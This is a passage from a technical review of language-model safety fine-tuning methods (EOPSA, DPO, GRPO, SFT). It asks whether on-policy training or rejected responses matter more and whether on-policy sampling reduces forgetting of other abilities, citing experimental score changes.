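EOPSA and boundary-aware training show that a model can become much safer without explicit rejected responses. They don't show that on-policy training matters more than having a negative. EOPSA lowers the probability of the model's harmful continuations, which therefore act as negatives. Boundary-aware training has no rejected responses, but it doesn't resample during training either. Neither study included DPO, so it is unknown whether adding rejected responses would have improved the results. DPO can also directly teach the boundary between harmful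 and harmless requests by making a needless refusal the rejected response to a harmless prompt, as in the *Nemotron 3 Nano* data.

### Does on-policy training cause less forgetting?

The clearest evidence that the choice affects other abilities comes from *Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much worse the models became at other tasks, including two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

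For the two largest models, SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers lowered the average score on the other tasks by about 25 points. GRPO lowered it by less than 1 point, even though it improved the target tasks more. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model usually made little difference.

SFT caused severe forgetting when it used correct answers sampled once from the starting model, but little or none when new answers were sampled before each pass. The model wrote the answers in both cases, so how recently it wrote them seems to matter.

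Negatives don't seem necessary for this protection. The repeated SFT runs used only correct answers. Chen and colleagues also tested REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no further adjustment to the reward, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. REINFORCE lowered scores on other tasks by only 1.5 points on average, but it improved the target tasks much less than GRPO did, so part of the protection may have come from learning less.

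Chen and colleagues illustrate the cause with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. If the model is a single curve, training on outside examples preserves slightly more of the old knowledge than training on its own samples. If the model already has a separate curve for each, training on its own samples moves the new curve and leaves the old one almost intact, while training on outside examples takes probability from the old curve to cover the new task. A chat model that can already both help and refuse is probably more like the second case.

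The experiments aren't direct evidence about safety training. None of the target tasks was about safety, and the results average the safety tests with the others, so safety could have changed more or less than the average. The researchers also didn't test DPO. Helpfulness can also suffer when every round uses fresh samples, as seen in the gap between iterative DPO and PPO.

Results from safety training are mixed. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, ThinkSafe lowered the average reasoning score by 3.5 points and OPSA lowered it by 0.4. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used partly different models and tests, both lowered it by about 1.6 points. GRPO, which samples throughout training, lowered it by 2.2 points.

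Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the frozen teacher with the latest model every 100 updates, without EOPSA's limits on length or tokens. The share of safe responses from Qwen3-1.7B rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but its reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. The model trained on its own fresh answers in both runs, so on-policy sampling did not prevent the drop in reasoning when the teacher changed.
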